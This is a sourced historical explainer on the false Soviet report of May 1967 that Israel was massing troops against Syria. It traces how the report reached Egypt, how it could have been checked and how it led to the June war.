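# The false Soviet warning of May 1967 and the crisis it set off

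## What was the situation in the Middle East in spring 1967?

On 13 May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border to attack Syria. Richard Parker's *The June War* puts the alleged force at ten to thirteen brigades, depending on the source, which would have meant tens of thousands of soldiers. No such force was there, but within ten days Egypt had sent its army into the Sinai peninsula, made the United Nations peacekeepers leave and closed the Strait of Tiran, the only sea route to the Israeli port of Eilat. Israel attacked on 5 June. In six days it defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria and occupied Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights.

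The region was tense before the Soviet report arrived. Israel and Syria had fought an air battle five weeks earlier, and Egypt had a defence treaty with Syria but had so far avoided acting on it.

### The states and their leaders

Egypt had the largest army in the Arab world. In 1967 the country was still officially called the United Arab Republic (UAR), the name of its union with Syria, which had broken up in 1961, and documents of the time use that name. President Gamal Abdel Nasser claimed to lead all Arabs. Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer was vice-president and Nasser's deputy as commander-in-chief, and General Mohammed Fawzi was chief of staff.

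Part of this army was far from Israel, fighting for the republicans in Yemen's civil war against royalists backed by Saudi Arabia. In *Background of the June War*, the political scientist Bernard Reich (1968) estimated that the Yemen campaign cost about $250 million in 1966 alone. Egypt's national debt was $1.5 to $2 billion, much of it overdue, and the country could no longer get American wheat. Reich judged that Nasser's standing among Arabs had never been lower. Nasser had spent a year denouncing the monarchies of Jordan and Saudi Arabia as "reactionary", and his rivals responded by asking why he claimed to champion Palestine but stayed out of every fight with Israel.

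In Syria the left wing of the Ba'th, an Arab nationalist and socialist party, had seized power in February 1966 under General Salah Jadid. The new president, Nureddin al-Atasi, said openly that a war was needed to liberate Palestine. The government was radical, insecure and on bad terms with most of its neighbours.

The Soviet Union armed both Egypt and Syria. According to the classified CIA study *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (1970), Egypt depended almost completely on Moscow for military aid by 1965. After the Syrian coup, the Soviets greatly increased their aid to Damascus, and keeping the new regime in power became one of their main concerns in the region. In May 1966, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union would not "remain indifferent" to attempts to break the peace so near its borders. The study is an adversary's interpretation of Soviet motives,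 but the arms deliveries and public warnings are not in doubt.

Levi Eshkol was Israel's prime minister and, until the last days before the war, also its defence minister. General Yitzhak Rabin was chief of staff, and Abba Eban was foreign minister. Israel's wars with its neighbours in 1948 and 1949 had ended in armistice agreements rather than peace treaties, and no Arab state recognised it.

### Raids and disputed fields

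Palestinian guerrillas, many of them members of Fatah, were crossing into Israel to lay mines and set explosives. Israel held Syria responsible. The Syrian prime minister, Yusuf Zuayyin, said in October 1966 that his country would never act to curb the guerrillas, and the CIA study found that Syria was backing raids launched from Jordanian territory. In the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* (1967), dated 19 May, U Thant wrote that some recent attacks seemed to show a new level of organisation and training, but that he had no verified information about who directed them. Syria, Jordan and Lebanon had all officially denied responsibility.

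An attack on 8 May shows what worried the Israelis. According to Reich, raiders apparently came from Syria and went five miles into Israel. North of the Sea of Galilee they mined the main road, and they set off the explosive when an army vehicle drove over it.

Disputes over farming caused as much shooting as the guerrillas did. The 1949 armistice had left strips of demilitarised land between Israel and Syria, and the two sides disagreed about who could plough which field. A United Nations (1966) report on these zones found grievances on both sides. In one week of October 1966, Israel complained of Syrian fortifications at 28 points. Israel had kept UN observers away from two of its own fortified places since 1956, and it denied that Syria had any standing to complain about the zones. On the western bank of the Jordan, which Israel generally controlled, Arab villages had been demolished and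 their inhabitants were gone. Syria protested that Israelis were now farming the villagers' land.

The Israeli and Syrian armies both treated ploughing a field as a claim to territory. In June 1966 the Syrian chief of staff told the UN that if Israel insisted on working disputed land in the southern zone, his soldiers would hold their fire, but Syrian farmers would go into other fields that they had agreed to leave alone. A UN note from that summer records that he called this "cultivation against cultivation". In January 1967 the UN Truce Supervision Organization (UNTSO), whose unarmed observers watched the armistice lines, brought the two sides together to discuss the matter. They met three times but never reached the agreed agenda item, because each side insisted on raising broader issues first.

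Moshe Dayan, who became Israel's defence minister four days before the war, said in a 1976 interview that Israel had provoked more than 80 per cent of the border clashes with Syria. The usual method was to send a tractor to plough where the Syrians were likely to shoot. Dayan's percentage is rough, since he held no government post in the spring of 1967 and was speaking nine years later, but as a former chief of staff he knew the practice first-hand.

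### The defence pact of November 1966

Moscow had been urging Egypt and Syria to reconcile since the spring of 1966. On 12 October that year, it sent Israel a note claiming that Israeli troops had gathered on the Syrian border and were about to invade. UN investigators found nothing to support the claim. On 4 November, Egypt and Syria signed a mutual defence agreement in Cairo. The CIA study suggests, from the timing alone, that the false alarm may have helped bring them together.

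Under the agreement, Egypt and Syria would each treat an armed attack on the other as an attack on itself and come to its aid by all necessary means, including force. They also set up a joint command. American intelligence reports, as summarised in the Center for Israel Education's *November 4, 1966*, suggested that the Soviets had pushed the treaty to present Israel with a united front and to restrain the Syrians by tying them to Nasser. Eban doubted that Nasser could restrain them. The treaty could also put pressure on Nasser, who was easier to embarrass now that he had an obligation to defend Syria.

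Nasser had seen this danger during an earlier quarrel over Israel's diversion of the River Jordan. He asked a Palestinian congress in Cairo whether he should go to war whenever someone attacked Syria, and said that this would let Israel decide when he fought. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Syria and Egypt Differ on Attacking Israel; Now Syria Feels Abandoned* took his remarks from the Syrian press. The 1966 pact guarded against this danger with a rider specifying that "limited aggression" by Israel would not automatically require Egypt to intervene, according to the agency's *Syria and Egypt Fail to Reach Agreement on Defense Against Israel*, which relayed a *Washington Post* report of April 1967. The evidence for the rider is press reporting, not the treaty text, though Egypt acted that spring as if the rider existed.

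### Samu and the air battle of 7 April

Israel usually answered guerrilla attacks with reprisal raids, limited strikes into the country the attackers had come from. On 13 November 1966, nine days after the pact and two days after a mine had killed three Israeli soldiers, a large Israeli force with tanks and aircraft crossed into the West Bank, then under Jordanian rule. It destroyed dozens of houses in the village of Samu and fought the Jordanian troops who came to defend it. The UN Security Council censured Israel in *Resolution 228 (1966)* and warned that reprisals "cannot be tolerated". Fourteen of the fifteen members voted in favour, and New Zealand abstained. King Hussein of Jordan, whose subjects had suffered for raids that Syria encouraged, began to taunt Nasser for doing nothing.

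The next big clash, on 7 April, was with Syria itself. The CIA's *Syria-Israeli Situation* (1967), a memorandum written the same day, describes it hour by hour. At about 9.45 in the morning, Syrian troops opened fire with automatic weapons on armoured Israeli tractors near Haon, a village in the demilitarised zone beside the Sea of Galilee. The Israelis fired back. The Syrians then used tanks and mortars, the Israelis did the same, and both sides sent up jet fighters. UN observers tried and failed to stop the fighting. People in Damascus, seventy miles to the north, watched a dogfight over their city.

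Israel first said it had shot down six Syrian MiG-21s, then seven, with no losses of its own. Damascus Radio said Syria had lost four aircraft and shot down five Israeli ones. Later accounts usually put the Syrian losses at six. Israel had carried out its deepest air strikes into Syria up to that time, against Soviet-supplied aircraft.

The memorandum predicted that Syria was unlikely to get meaningful help from its Arab friends, and for the next five weeks it got none. Cairo printed the Syrian communiqués without comment. Reich cites a report that Syria had asked for assistance and that Egypt had refused, saying the defence agreement was "not automatic". A Jordanian newspaper pointed out that Egyptian soldiers were busy fighting fellow Arabs in Yemen.

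Egypt sent its air force commander to Damascus, and then its prime minister, Sidqi Soliman. As Soliman arrived, Zuayyin was accusing Israel of plotting to attack "at any hour", according to *Israel Accused Of Attack Plot*, a news report in Papers Past. The visits seem to have changed little. The air force commander was reportedly scathing about Syria's air defences, and the Syrian chief of staff said his country had no room for new airbases, which ruled out stationing Egyptian squadrons there.

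In early May, Egypt's promise to Syria still had the limit that Nasser had wanted. Egypt could stay out if Israel carried out a raid or even fought Syria in the air for a day, but not if Israel launched a full-scale attack of the kind the Soviet report of 13 May described.

### What the 1956 war had left behind

Nasser's Arab critics also accused him of sheltering behind the United Nations. In 1956 Israel, Britain and France had attacked Egypt, and Israel had captured Sinai, including Sharm el-Sheikh, the post that overlooks the Strait of Tiran. Israel withdrew under American and Soviet pressure. The United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF) then took up positions on the Egyptian side of the line, in Sinai and the Gaza Strip, with Egypt's consent. By May 1967 it had 3,393 men from seven countries along a 117-mile frontier, according to *The Arab-Israel Crisis* (1967), a news digest compiled by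 Keesing's Record of World Events during the crisis. A small detachment stood at Sharm el-Sheikh. For ten years the border had been quiet and Israeli ships had sailed through the strait, and the United States had assured Israel that it would support their right of passage.

### The crisis day by day

The dates below come mainly from Keesing's Record of World Events, Reich and a summary by the State Department's historians. The text of Amer's mobilisation order is in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai* (1967). Accounts sometimes differ by a day because an order, its announcement and the formal diplomatic step did not always happen on the same day. For example, Nasser declared the strait closed in a speech on 22 May, but many accounts date the closure to the 23rd.

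| Date (1967) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | The Soviet Union tells Egypt that Israel is massing troops to attack Syria. |
| 14 May | Amer orders mobilisation and puts the Egyptian armed forces on full alert from 14.30. Fawzi leaves for Damascus. |
| 15 May | Egyptian troops move through Cairo on their way to Sinai. Washington learns of the alert. |
| 16 May | Egypt proclaims a state of emergency. Fawzi asks the UNEF commander, General Indar Jit Rikhye, to pull his troops back from the border. |
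| 17 May | Egypt and Syria announce that they are ready for combat and allege an Israeli build-up on both their borders. |
| 18 May | Egypt formally asks U Thant to withdraw UNEF altogether. He agrees. |
| 19 May | UNEF officially ceases its duties on the border. U Thant reports that UN observers have found no troop concentrations on the Israeli-Syrian line. |
| 21 May | Egyptian troops occupy Sharm el-Sheikh. Egypt and Israel announce the call-up of reservists. |
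| 22 May | Eshkol proposes that both sides reduce their forces. Nasser announces that the Strait of Tiran is closed to Israeli ships and to strategic cargoes for Israel. |
| 23 May | Eshkol calls the closure an act of aggression. President Lyndon Johnson of the United States calls it illegal. |
| 25 May | The Egyptian war minister, Shams Badran, begins talks in Moscow that last until 28 May. Eban arrives in Washington. |
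| 26 May | Johnson urges Eban not to let Israel start a war. Nasser says that if war comes, Egypt's aim will be to destroy Israel. |
| 28 May | The Israeli cabinet postpones military action to give diplomacy more time. |
| 30 May | Egypt and Jordan sign a defence pact. |
| 31 May | Nasser tells an American visitor, Robert Anderson, that he wants to send a vice-president to Washington. War breaks out before the trip. |
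| 1 June | Israel forms a government of national unity, with Dayan as defence minister. |
| 4 June | Iraq joins the Egyptian-Jordanian pact. The Israeli cabinet decides on war. |
| 5 June | Israel attacks Egypt's airfields in the morning, and the war begins. |

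## What exactly did the Soviet Union tell Egypt?

Soviet officials warned Egypt on 13 May 1967 that the Israeli troops supposedly massing near the Syrian border would attack by land and air between 17 and 21 May. They gave the warning in Moscow and again in Cairo. They also advised Egypt to prepare itself, but to keep calm and stay out of any fighting.

Historians have no Soviet text of the warning and have had to piece it together from accounts that are each incomplete. Parker, who was political counsellor at the American embassy in Cairo during the crisis, went to Moscow in 1990 to question Soviet officials. Two years later he still could not say exactly what the Soviets had done, and he found that the Egyptian accounts contradicted one another.

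### The intercepted message

The best evidence from the day itself is a message sent from Moscow to Cairo through Egyptian channels on 13 May. American intelligence had an intercept of it, and Carolyn Ekedahl, the analyst who led the CIA's 1970 study, summarised the contents. According to the message, Vladimir Semenov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, had warned the Egyptians that Israel would attack Syria by land and air during a particular five-day period. The message added that Anwar Sadat, who was in Moscow leading a delegation, had the same information. Sadat was then speaker of Egypt's parliament and later became the country's president.

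The Egyptians were likely to believe Semenov. They valued him as a friendly voice in the Soviet foreign ministry, according to Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*. He also knew the allegation well. In May 1966 he had delivered Moscow's first official protest to Israel about troop concentrations on the Syrian border, according to Ginor's *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967* (2003).

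The intercept is second-hand evidence, an Egyptian report of a Soviet official's words that the American analyst Ekedahl summarized three years later. The summary gives no brigade figure, though the message itself may have included one. The message is especially valuable because it dates from 13 May, before the war, while almost every other account comes from someone who had a defeat to explain.

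### Three channels

Elbahtimy worked from Egyptian records and testimony, including his own interviews with Shams Badran, Egypt's war minister in 1967. He identifies at least three routes by which the warning reached Nasser. Soviet officials first told Sadat, who had stopped briefly in Moscow on his way home from North Korea. The Soviets then separately told Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry in Cairo. According to Elbahtimy, they alleged a force of around 11 brigades.

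Sadat wrote in his memoir, *In Search of Identity* (1978), that Semenov and other officials who saw him off at Moscow airport told him of ten Israeli brigades on the Syrian border. When he reached Cairo, he found that Nasser had already heard this. Some later accounts say that Nikolai Podgorny, the Soviet head of state, gave Sadat the warning. Sadat may have heard it from both men, but a warning from Podgorny would have carried more weight than one from Semenov, a deputy minister.

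The order of events is also in dispute. *May 1967* (2017), a blog post by the editor of *The Middle East Journal*, puts Sadat's visit to Moscow soon after the message of 13 May. The intercept counts against this, because Sadat was already in Moscow and had the information when the message went out. Elbahtimy's order, in which the warning came through Sadat first and then through the Cairo channels, fits the intercept better.

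The report looked more solid because it came through several channels. In his broadcast of 9 June, four days after the Israeli attack, Nasser gave three reasons for believing it: the Syrians had provided definite information, Egypt's own intelligence had corroborated it, and "our friends in the Soviet Union" had informed the parliamentary delegation in Moscow (Nasser, 1967, *Radio Broadcast to the Nation Announcing Presidential Resignation*).

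Nasser's three sources may all have been repeating one Soviet claim. The CIA study found that the Soviets had given the report to Syria as well as Egypt, and Egyptian intelligence was among the bodies they told in Cairo. Egyptian intelligence may also have had evidence of its own, but Nasser did not describe any.

In a rival version, Syria told Egypt first. Parker attributes this version to the journalist Eric Rouleau, among others, but could not confirm it. The CIA study concluded that the report had apparently started with neither Syria nor Egypt.

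### How the accounts differ

Egypt's first official version came the next day, 14 May, in Amer's battle order. The Jewish Virtual Library's text of the order refers to "reliable reports" of "huge Israeli troop concentrations", but gives no figure or date for the attack and does not mention the Soviet Union. Amer claimed that Israel aimed to overthrow the Syrian government, install a "reactionary" one and suppress the movement for the liberation of Palestine. Ekedahl's summary of the intercept does not mention any aims. Amer may have taken them from another Soviet channel or from Israeli leaders' public threats.

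On 22 May, Nasser told air force officers in Sinai that Egypt had received "accurate information" on 13 May about 11 to 13 Israeli brigades, some south of Lake Tiberias (the Sea of Galilee) and the rest north of it (Nasser, 1967, *Closing of the Gulf of Aqaba*). He said Israel had decided to attack from 17 May. A second translation, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Six-Day War*, has "definite information" but gives the same range, so the number is unlikely to be a translation error.

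In that speech Nasser did not say who had given Egypt the information. He named the Soviets only after the defeat, on 9 June and again on 23 July, when, according to the CIA study, he repeated that they had told the parliamentary delegation. By then he had a reason to share the blame for mobilising, but the intercept supports his main claim that the information came from Moscow.

In a report on the war to the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party on 20 June, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev confirmed that Moscow had warned Egypt. In the version that Moscow sent to the Polish leadership, *On Soviet Policy following the Israeli Aggression in the Middle East* (Brezhnev, 1967), he said that reports of a planned attack on "Syria and other Arab countries" had arrived in mid-May, and that the Politburo had decided to warn both Egypt and Syria. Both governments replied that their forces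 were on full alert.

Brezhnev's report is good evidence that the warning was an official act rather than one diplomat's indiscretion. The historian Stefan Meining later found a German copy in the files of the East German secret police, according to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Origins of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War*. The report is less reliable on details. The published English translation of the Polish version has many omissions and does not give the number of brigades or a date of attack. It also names Sergei Vinogradov as the Soviet ambassador whom Nasser met on 22 May, although Dmitri Pozhidaev held the post until that August.

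| Account | Who passed on the information | Size of the Israeli force |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted message, 13 May (CIA) | Semenov told the Egyptians in Moscow; Sadat also knew | No figure in the CIA summary |
| Amer's battle order, 14 May (Jewish Virtual Library) | Unnamed "reliable reports" | "Huge" |
| Nasser, 22 May | Unnamed; Syria had the same information | About 11 to 13 brigades |
| Nasser, 9 June | Syria, Egyptian intelligence, and the Soviets through the delegation in Moscow | No figure |
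| Brezhnev, 20 June | The Soviet leadership warned Egypt and Syria | No figure |
| Sadat's memoir, 1978 | Semenov and another official told Sadat at Moscow airport | Ten brigades |
| Elbahtimy, from Egyptian sources | The Soviets told Sadat, Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry | Around 11 brigades |

All the brigade figures come from the Egyptian side. Nasser gave a range, possibly because the channels carried slightly different numbers, though no surviving account explains it. The exact number mattered little to Egypt, because even ten brigades would have meant a full-scale invasion, which the pact with Syria covered.

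The expected date changed as people repeated the report. Semenov had given a five-day period. Nasser spoke of an attack "as of May 17", and by the end of the month Egyptian and Soviet diplomats were simply saying 17 May. When Nasser made his speech on 22 May, Semenov's five days had passed without an attack.

Russia's foreign intelligence service has since made a broader claim on its website, that Soviet intelligence learned the date of Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt and Syria in advance and told Arab leaders, who undervalued the information. Ginor and her co-author Gideon Remez, who quote the statement, argue that it cannot refer only to the mid-May warning because it includes Egypt as a target. The service gave no date or document, so the claim adds little to what is known about 13 May.

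### The advice to stay calm

In the intercepted message, the Soviets warned Egypt and advised it to be prepared, stay calm and not let Israel draw it into fighting. They had also told the Syrians to stay calm and give Israel no opportunity for military operations. Moscow favoured informing the UN Security Council before Israel could act. It had similarly combined a warning with advice to be cautious in October 1966, when it alleged an earlier build-up.

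Moscow would hardly have told its allies to avoid fighting if it had hoped for an Arab attack on Israel. The advice fits better with an attempt to deter Israel by having Egypt visibly support Syria. But it could also fit Ginor's view that the Soviets meant Egypt to provoke an Israeli first strike, which would give them grounds to intervene against the "aggressor". If she is right, the advice would have served the plan by helping to ensure that Israel attacked first.

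The message also bears on Egypt's responsibility for what followed. "Be prepared" could reasonably cover the alert of 14 May, and perhaps some movement of troops. The summary of the message does not suggest that Egypt should remove the UN force from Sinai or close the Strait of Tiran. Brezhnev told the Central Committee that the demand for the peacekeepers to leave had surprised Moscow, and that Egypt had not informed Moscow of the closure in advance. He was defending his own policy, but the intercept gives no reason to doubt him on either point.

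Nasser told his audiences about the Soviet warning but did not say that Moscow had urged caution from the beginning. In his resignation broadcast he did mention a later Soviet appeal not to fire first, which an envoy had brought him at 3:30 one morning in late May. Listeners in Egypt therefore knew that a friendly great power had vouched for the threat, but not that it had recommended going to the United Nations.

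Egypt mobilised the day after the warning without first taking the matter to the Security Council. Syria did somewhat more to involve the UN. Parker records that its UN delegate, George Tomeh, and its representative on the armistice commission it shared with Israel both told UN authorities that Syria expected an attack. Moscow then did not follow its own recommendation to use the Security Council. On 24 May the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, held up a Council discussion of the crisis by refusing to take part. By then Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, and a debate would have exposed its conduct to scrutiny as well as Israel's.

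### Who else heard the warning

Moscow also warned Syria at about the same time, and Nasser said that the Syrians already had the information when Egypt contacted them on 14 May. Between 15 and 19 May the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reportedly told every Arab ambassador in Moscow that Israel was going to attack Syria and offered them every assistance, including military aid. Ekedahl thought it highly unlikely that he had promised so much.

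Reports from Arab diplomats show how such a promise could become exaggerated. On 15 May the Syrian ambassador in Moscow told Damascus that the Soviets had given general assurances of support, which he took to include military intervention. The next day the Egyptian ambassador in Damascus informed Cairo that Moscow would support Syria "to the extent of military intervention". The Syrian ambassador later corrected himself, saying that Soviet help would not go that far. The CIA could not establish whether the correction reached Cairo. Ekedahl suspected that the Syrians might have withheld it so that Egypt would not back off.

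The allegation became public on 18 May, when Moscow radio told its domestic audience that Israeli troops were gathering on the Syrian frontier. The broadcaster said that some observers were comparing the situation to the eve of the Suez war of 1956, and that Syria had no choice but to put its army on alert. He added that the Egyptian-Syrian defence treaty was now in operation. The next day the Novosti press agency distributed a dispatch in Arab countries promising that the Soviet Union would not stand idly by if Israel attacked Syria, but Soviet newspapers did not print it.

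On 23 May the Soviet government itself accused Israel of preparing to attack Syria, and warned that an aggressor would meet "strong opposition" from the Soviet Union as well as from the Arabs. The statement came hours after TASS had reported Nasser's closure of the strait, but did not mention the closure. The Soviet broadcasts and statements told the Arab public about an alleged Israeli threat and Soviet support, but the CIA's account of them includes no call for calm like the one Semenov had made in private.

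The Security Council finally discussed the crisis on 29 May. The Egyptian ambassador, al-Quni, repeated the report of an Israeli plan to attack Syria. Fedorenko supported him, saying that the Arabs had precise information about the troop concentrations and Israel's intention to attack on 17 May, twelve days before the meeting.

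## Was there any Israeli build-up, and how could it be checked?

Israel had no invasion force on the Syrian border in mid-May 1967. UN observers there found no troop concentrations, and American information contradicted the Soviet report. Israel began calling up reservists around 18 May, when the Egyptian army was already moving into Sinai. The 1970 CIA study said without qualification that the Soviet report was untrue.

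Officials in Cairo could test the report at the time by consulting the UN, asking the Americans, or working out whether Israel had enough soldiers to do what the Soviets alleged. Each check had a weakness, and Israel's denials carried little weight with people who already distrusted Israel.

### What the UN observers found

On 19 May, U Thant wrote to the Security Council that there had been persistent reports of troop movements in the previous few days, particularly on the Israeli side of the line with Syria. He said UNTSO observers had confirmed that neither Israel nor Syria had massed troops along the line or moved them in significant numbers. He also passed on Israel's assurance that there were no unusual troop concentrations or movements, that there would be none, and that its forces would not act unless the other side acted first.

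The observers' finding is better evidence than the Israeli assurance, because the observers had no stake in the dispute. The assurance also committed Israel to less than it seems to. Israel always had some troops in the north, so it could deny only "unusual" ones. And because it held Syria responsible for guerrilla raids, it could treat the next mine on a road as Syria acting first.

Egypt heard the Israeli denial early. Eshkol told the Israeli parliament on 22 May (*Six-Day War*, 1967) that before any Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal, Israel had told the UN that the allegation was baseless. The UN then passed the denial on to Middle Eastern capitals, including Cairo. In a letter of 1 June, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces, Eshkol added that UNTSO's chief of staff, General Odd Bull, had checked the claims himself and informed the same capitals, but he did not date Bull's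 message. According to the United Nations record, Eban told the General Assembly on 19 June that the Secretary-General had established the facts "by 9 May". This is probably a slip for 19 May, the date of U Thant's report.

U Thant did not say where the observers had looked, or how far behind the border. Their job was to watch the armistice line, and even there Israel barred them from two of its fortified places. They might have missed troops in camps twenty miles back.

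Events on the Egyptian border that week show how much the UN could miss. U Thant wrote in the same report that troop movements there did not seem to have reached "alarming proportions" by the evening of 19 May. Yet about 60,000 Egyptian soldiers had crossed into Sinai by 20 May, according to an estimate printed with Eshkol's statement, though many were probably still well behind the frontier. The observers on the Syrian line could therefore be confident that no army was about to cross, but less confident that none was gathering farther back.

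### Inspections on both sides of the line

The UN had a more thorough method. Its chief observer could propose a special check of both sides of the border, but both governments had to consent. Eshkol told parliament of four such proposals in the previous two years.

| Date and proposer | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 1965, chief UN observer | Israel agreed the next day; Syria did not reply | No check |
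| 3 June 1966, UN | Both sides agreed | The UN made the check |
| 19 October 1966, Israel | Eshkol did not describe Syria's reply | The UN made the check |
| 15 April 1967, chief UN observer | Israel agreed on 18 April; Eshkol blamed Syria's attitude for the failure | No check |

Eshkol said Syria had prevented another check in the first week of May. It had then failed to answer a request from the chairman of the Israeli-Syrian armistice commission to confirm that there were no Israeli concentrations, although Israel had agreed the same day. Eban later told the General Assembly Syria had twice refused a "simultaneous and reciprocal" inspection.

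These are Israeli accounts of Syrian behaviour, and both men were arguing a case. U Thant gave them some indirect support when he reported that a firm Syrian position had stalled the commission's talks on farming. Syria may have wanted to keep inspectors away because a check of both sides would have covered its own fortifications. Nobody made a joint inspection in May 1967, and U Thant's finding apparently rested on the observers' ordinary reports and whatever further checks Bull could make without Syria's cooperation.

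The October check followed a false Soviet alarm that same month. On 3 February 1967 the Soviet government newspaper *Izvestiya* again claimed that Israel was concentrating large forces on the Syrian border, and also that Israel was calling up reservists and putting its forces on alert. The CIA study calls this claim unfounded too. Egypt therefore had reason to ask for evidence when Moscow repeated the allegation in May. But the earlier false alarms did not prove that the new one was false, because Israel could have begun preparing an attack since then.

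### The invitation to the Soviet ambassador

Israel also offered to show the Soviets the border, but Dmitri Chuvakhin, the Soviet ambassador to Israel, did not take up the offer. Later writers often mention several invitations and refusals, but the two Israeli statements from the following weeks are less definite.

Eshkol gave his version in a letter of 1 June replying to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. He wrote that when "organs of Arab propaganda" claimed Israel was massing troops to attack Syria, he had invited the ambassador to visit the frontier and see for himself that this was untrue. The ambassador "did not respond to our invitation", in the Jewish Virtual Library's translation.

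Eban gave a more dramatic account to the General Assembly on 19 June. He said the ambassador had once complained to Eshkol of heavy troop concentrations in northern Israel. Eshkol invited him to leave with him "that very moment" for any part of the country he liked, and the ambassador "brusquely refused". Eban was speaking in public after the war, in answer to Kosygin, who had that morning repeated the claim about mid-May. Eshkol's milder account is probably more reliable, because he was writing to Chuvakhin's head of government, who could easily ask the ambassador what had happened.

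Neither man dated the invitation. Arab or Soviet claims of a build-up had circulated in October 1966 and in February and April 1967, so Eshkol could have been recalling an earlier conversation. But in the letter he goes straight on to Bull's check and U Thant's report of 19 May, which makes May 1967 more likely. A later meeting can be dated to the evening of 26 May, when, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State*, sent the next day, Chuvakhin delivered a Soviet note advising caution. The note was Kosygin's message of 26 May, in which he wrote that both sides were increasing their forces. That was true by then, and he did not repeat the charge that Israel had been about to attack Syria.

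A trip to the border would not have settled whether Israel was massing troops, because Chuvakhin was a diplomat, not a military inspector, and would have been travelling with the Israelis. But if Eban was right that Chuvakhin could choose the place and leave at once, Israel would have had no time to hide an army, and the trip would have been an easy way to test the Soviet claim. He may have declined because the visit would have helped Israel to discredit that claim.

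### Did Israel have enough soldiers?

Egyptian staff officers could have tested the report from Cairo. Fully mobilised, the Israeli army had about 250,000 soldiers and 25 brigades. Nearly three-quarters of the soldiers were reservists, so roughly 62,500 were on active service before a call-up.

Nasser spoke of 11 to 13 Israeli brigades near the Syrian border. Brigade sizes varied by type, so estimating the number of men requires an assumption. At 3,500 men per brigade, the alleged force would have been 38,500 to 45,500 men, or 62 to 73 per cent of the standing army. The table shows the results for smaller and larger brigades.

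| Assumed men per brigade | Eleven brigades | Thirteen brigades | Share of the 62,500 on active service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 27,500 | 32,500 | 44 to 52% |
| 3,500 | 38,500 | 45,500 | 62 to 73% |
| 4,500 | 49,500 | 58,500 | 79 to 94% |

Even the lowest figures would have put close to half of Israel's standing army on one front of roughly fifty miles. The rest would have had to guard the borders with Egypt, Jordan and Lebanon, train recruits and run the army's bases. Many of the 62,500 did such work permanently and belonged to no fighting brigade, so the build-up would have taken an even larger share of the troops available to fight.

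The number of brigades also shows that a force of the alleged size would have needed a large call-up of reservists. Eleven to thirteen brigades was about half of all Israel could raise. If standing soldiers made up the same share of the brigades as of the army, only about six brigades could have fought without reservists. That estimate is rough, but the true number would have to be nearly double for Israel to have had eleven.

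People in Israel would have noticed a build-up, because reservists had to leave their jobs and travel to their units, and the country had few workers to spare. When the full call-up came later in May, Eban recalled, it left Israel's economy and commerce "beating with feeble pulse". Foreign journalists and diplomats, including the staff of the Soviet embassy, could see this kind of disruption without going near the Syrian border.

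Egypt's deployment gives an idea of how visible a force of this size could be. By Eshkol's estimate, Egyptian strength in Sinai rose from 35,000 to 80,000 men between 14 and 22 May. That increase of 45,000 was about as large as the army Israel was supposed to have gathered against Syria. Israel had news of the Egyptian movement by the night of 15 May, and Washington learned of the Egyptian alert that day. The comparison is imperfect, because Egypt moved its troops openly and in daylight, while Israel would have tried to hide a force meant for a surprise attack. But Israel would have had to hide it in a much smaller and more crowded area.

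### What Israel did have in the north

U Thant, Eshkol and Eban did not say how many Israeli troops were in the north in mid-May, but the army's organisation in June, when the whole country was mobilised for war, sets an upper limit. Israel's Northern Command then had five brigades: the Golani, Carmeli and Alexandroni infantry brigades and two armoured ones. That is less than half the number that Nasser said had been there three weeks earlier. The two armoured brigades went to fight Jordan, and another came up from the south to reinforce the Syrian front.

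Golani was a regular brigade, while Carmeli and Alexandroni were reserve brigades. Before the call-up, the north probably had Golani, some border garrisons, and tanks and guns like those that had fired on Syria on 7 April. These were enough for the kind of reprisal raid Israeli leaders were publicly threatening, and the air force could strike Syria without any brigades on the border. The evidence against the Soviet report rules out a gathering invasion force, but it does not show that Syria was safe from a smaller attack.

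### When Israel called up its reserves

The order of events also counts against the report. According to the CIA study, Israel did not reinforce its frontiers or mobilise its reserves until after Egypt had begun its build-up. Eshkol described the same sequence on 22 May, when he said that he had ordered a limited mobilisation in response to the Egyptian concentrations and the removal of the UN force. The introduction to his statement dates its start to 18 May, four days after Amer put the Egyptian forces on full alert. Accounts give different dates because the mobilisation was not publicly announced until 21 May, after the first call-up. By 26 May the Israeli armed forces were near their peak strength.

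Semenov had said the attack would come between 17 and 21 May. To invade Syria with eleven brigades on the 17th, Israel would have had to call up reservists several days earlier. It began a partial call-up on the 18th.

This argument depends on dates that nobody in Cairo could know on 13 May. Israel had designed its reserve system to put an army in the field within two or three days, so an inspector who found the border quiet on the 13th could not have ruled out a build-up by the 17th. Checks were useful only if repeated every day or two. The call-up of reserves was the best sign to watch for, because it would come before a large ground attack and was hard to hide. It would not have warned of an air strike, which Semenov had also predicted.

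Once Israel did mobilise, the evidence became harder to interpret. By the last week of May, observers could see an Israeli army preparing for war and could easily take this as proof that the Soviets had been right. They had to know that Egypt had moved first to see that Israel was reacting.

### What Washington knew and told Cairo

The State Department's historians record that the Soviet report was also untrue according to American information. But Washington did not know about the Soviet warning to Egypt and Syria on 13 May when it learned of the Egyptian alert two days later, so American diplomats were trying to calm a crisis without knowing what had set it off.

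The U.S. State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Posts* records that Under Secretary Eugene Rostow told the British and French ambassadors that the latest reports from Israel were "reassuring", but that Egypt's intentions were still unclear. The United States had urged restraint on Israel, Syria and Egypt. The British ambassador thought the situation was not serious enough for a Security Council meeting. Rostow asked whether to approach the Soviet Union, because it seemed to have restrained Syria in the past.

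That morning the American chargé d'affaires in Cairo, David Nes, had raised the crisis with the Egyptian foreign minister, Mahmoud Riad. Riad told him that Egypt was taking "all necessary military precautions" and would respond at once to any Israeli move.

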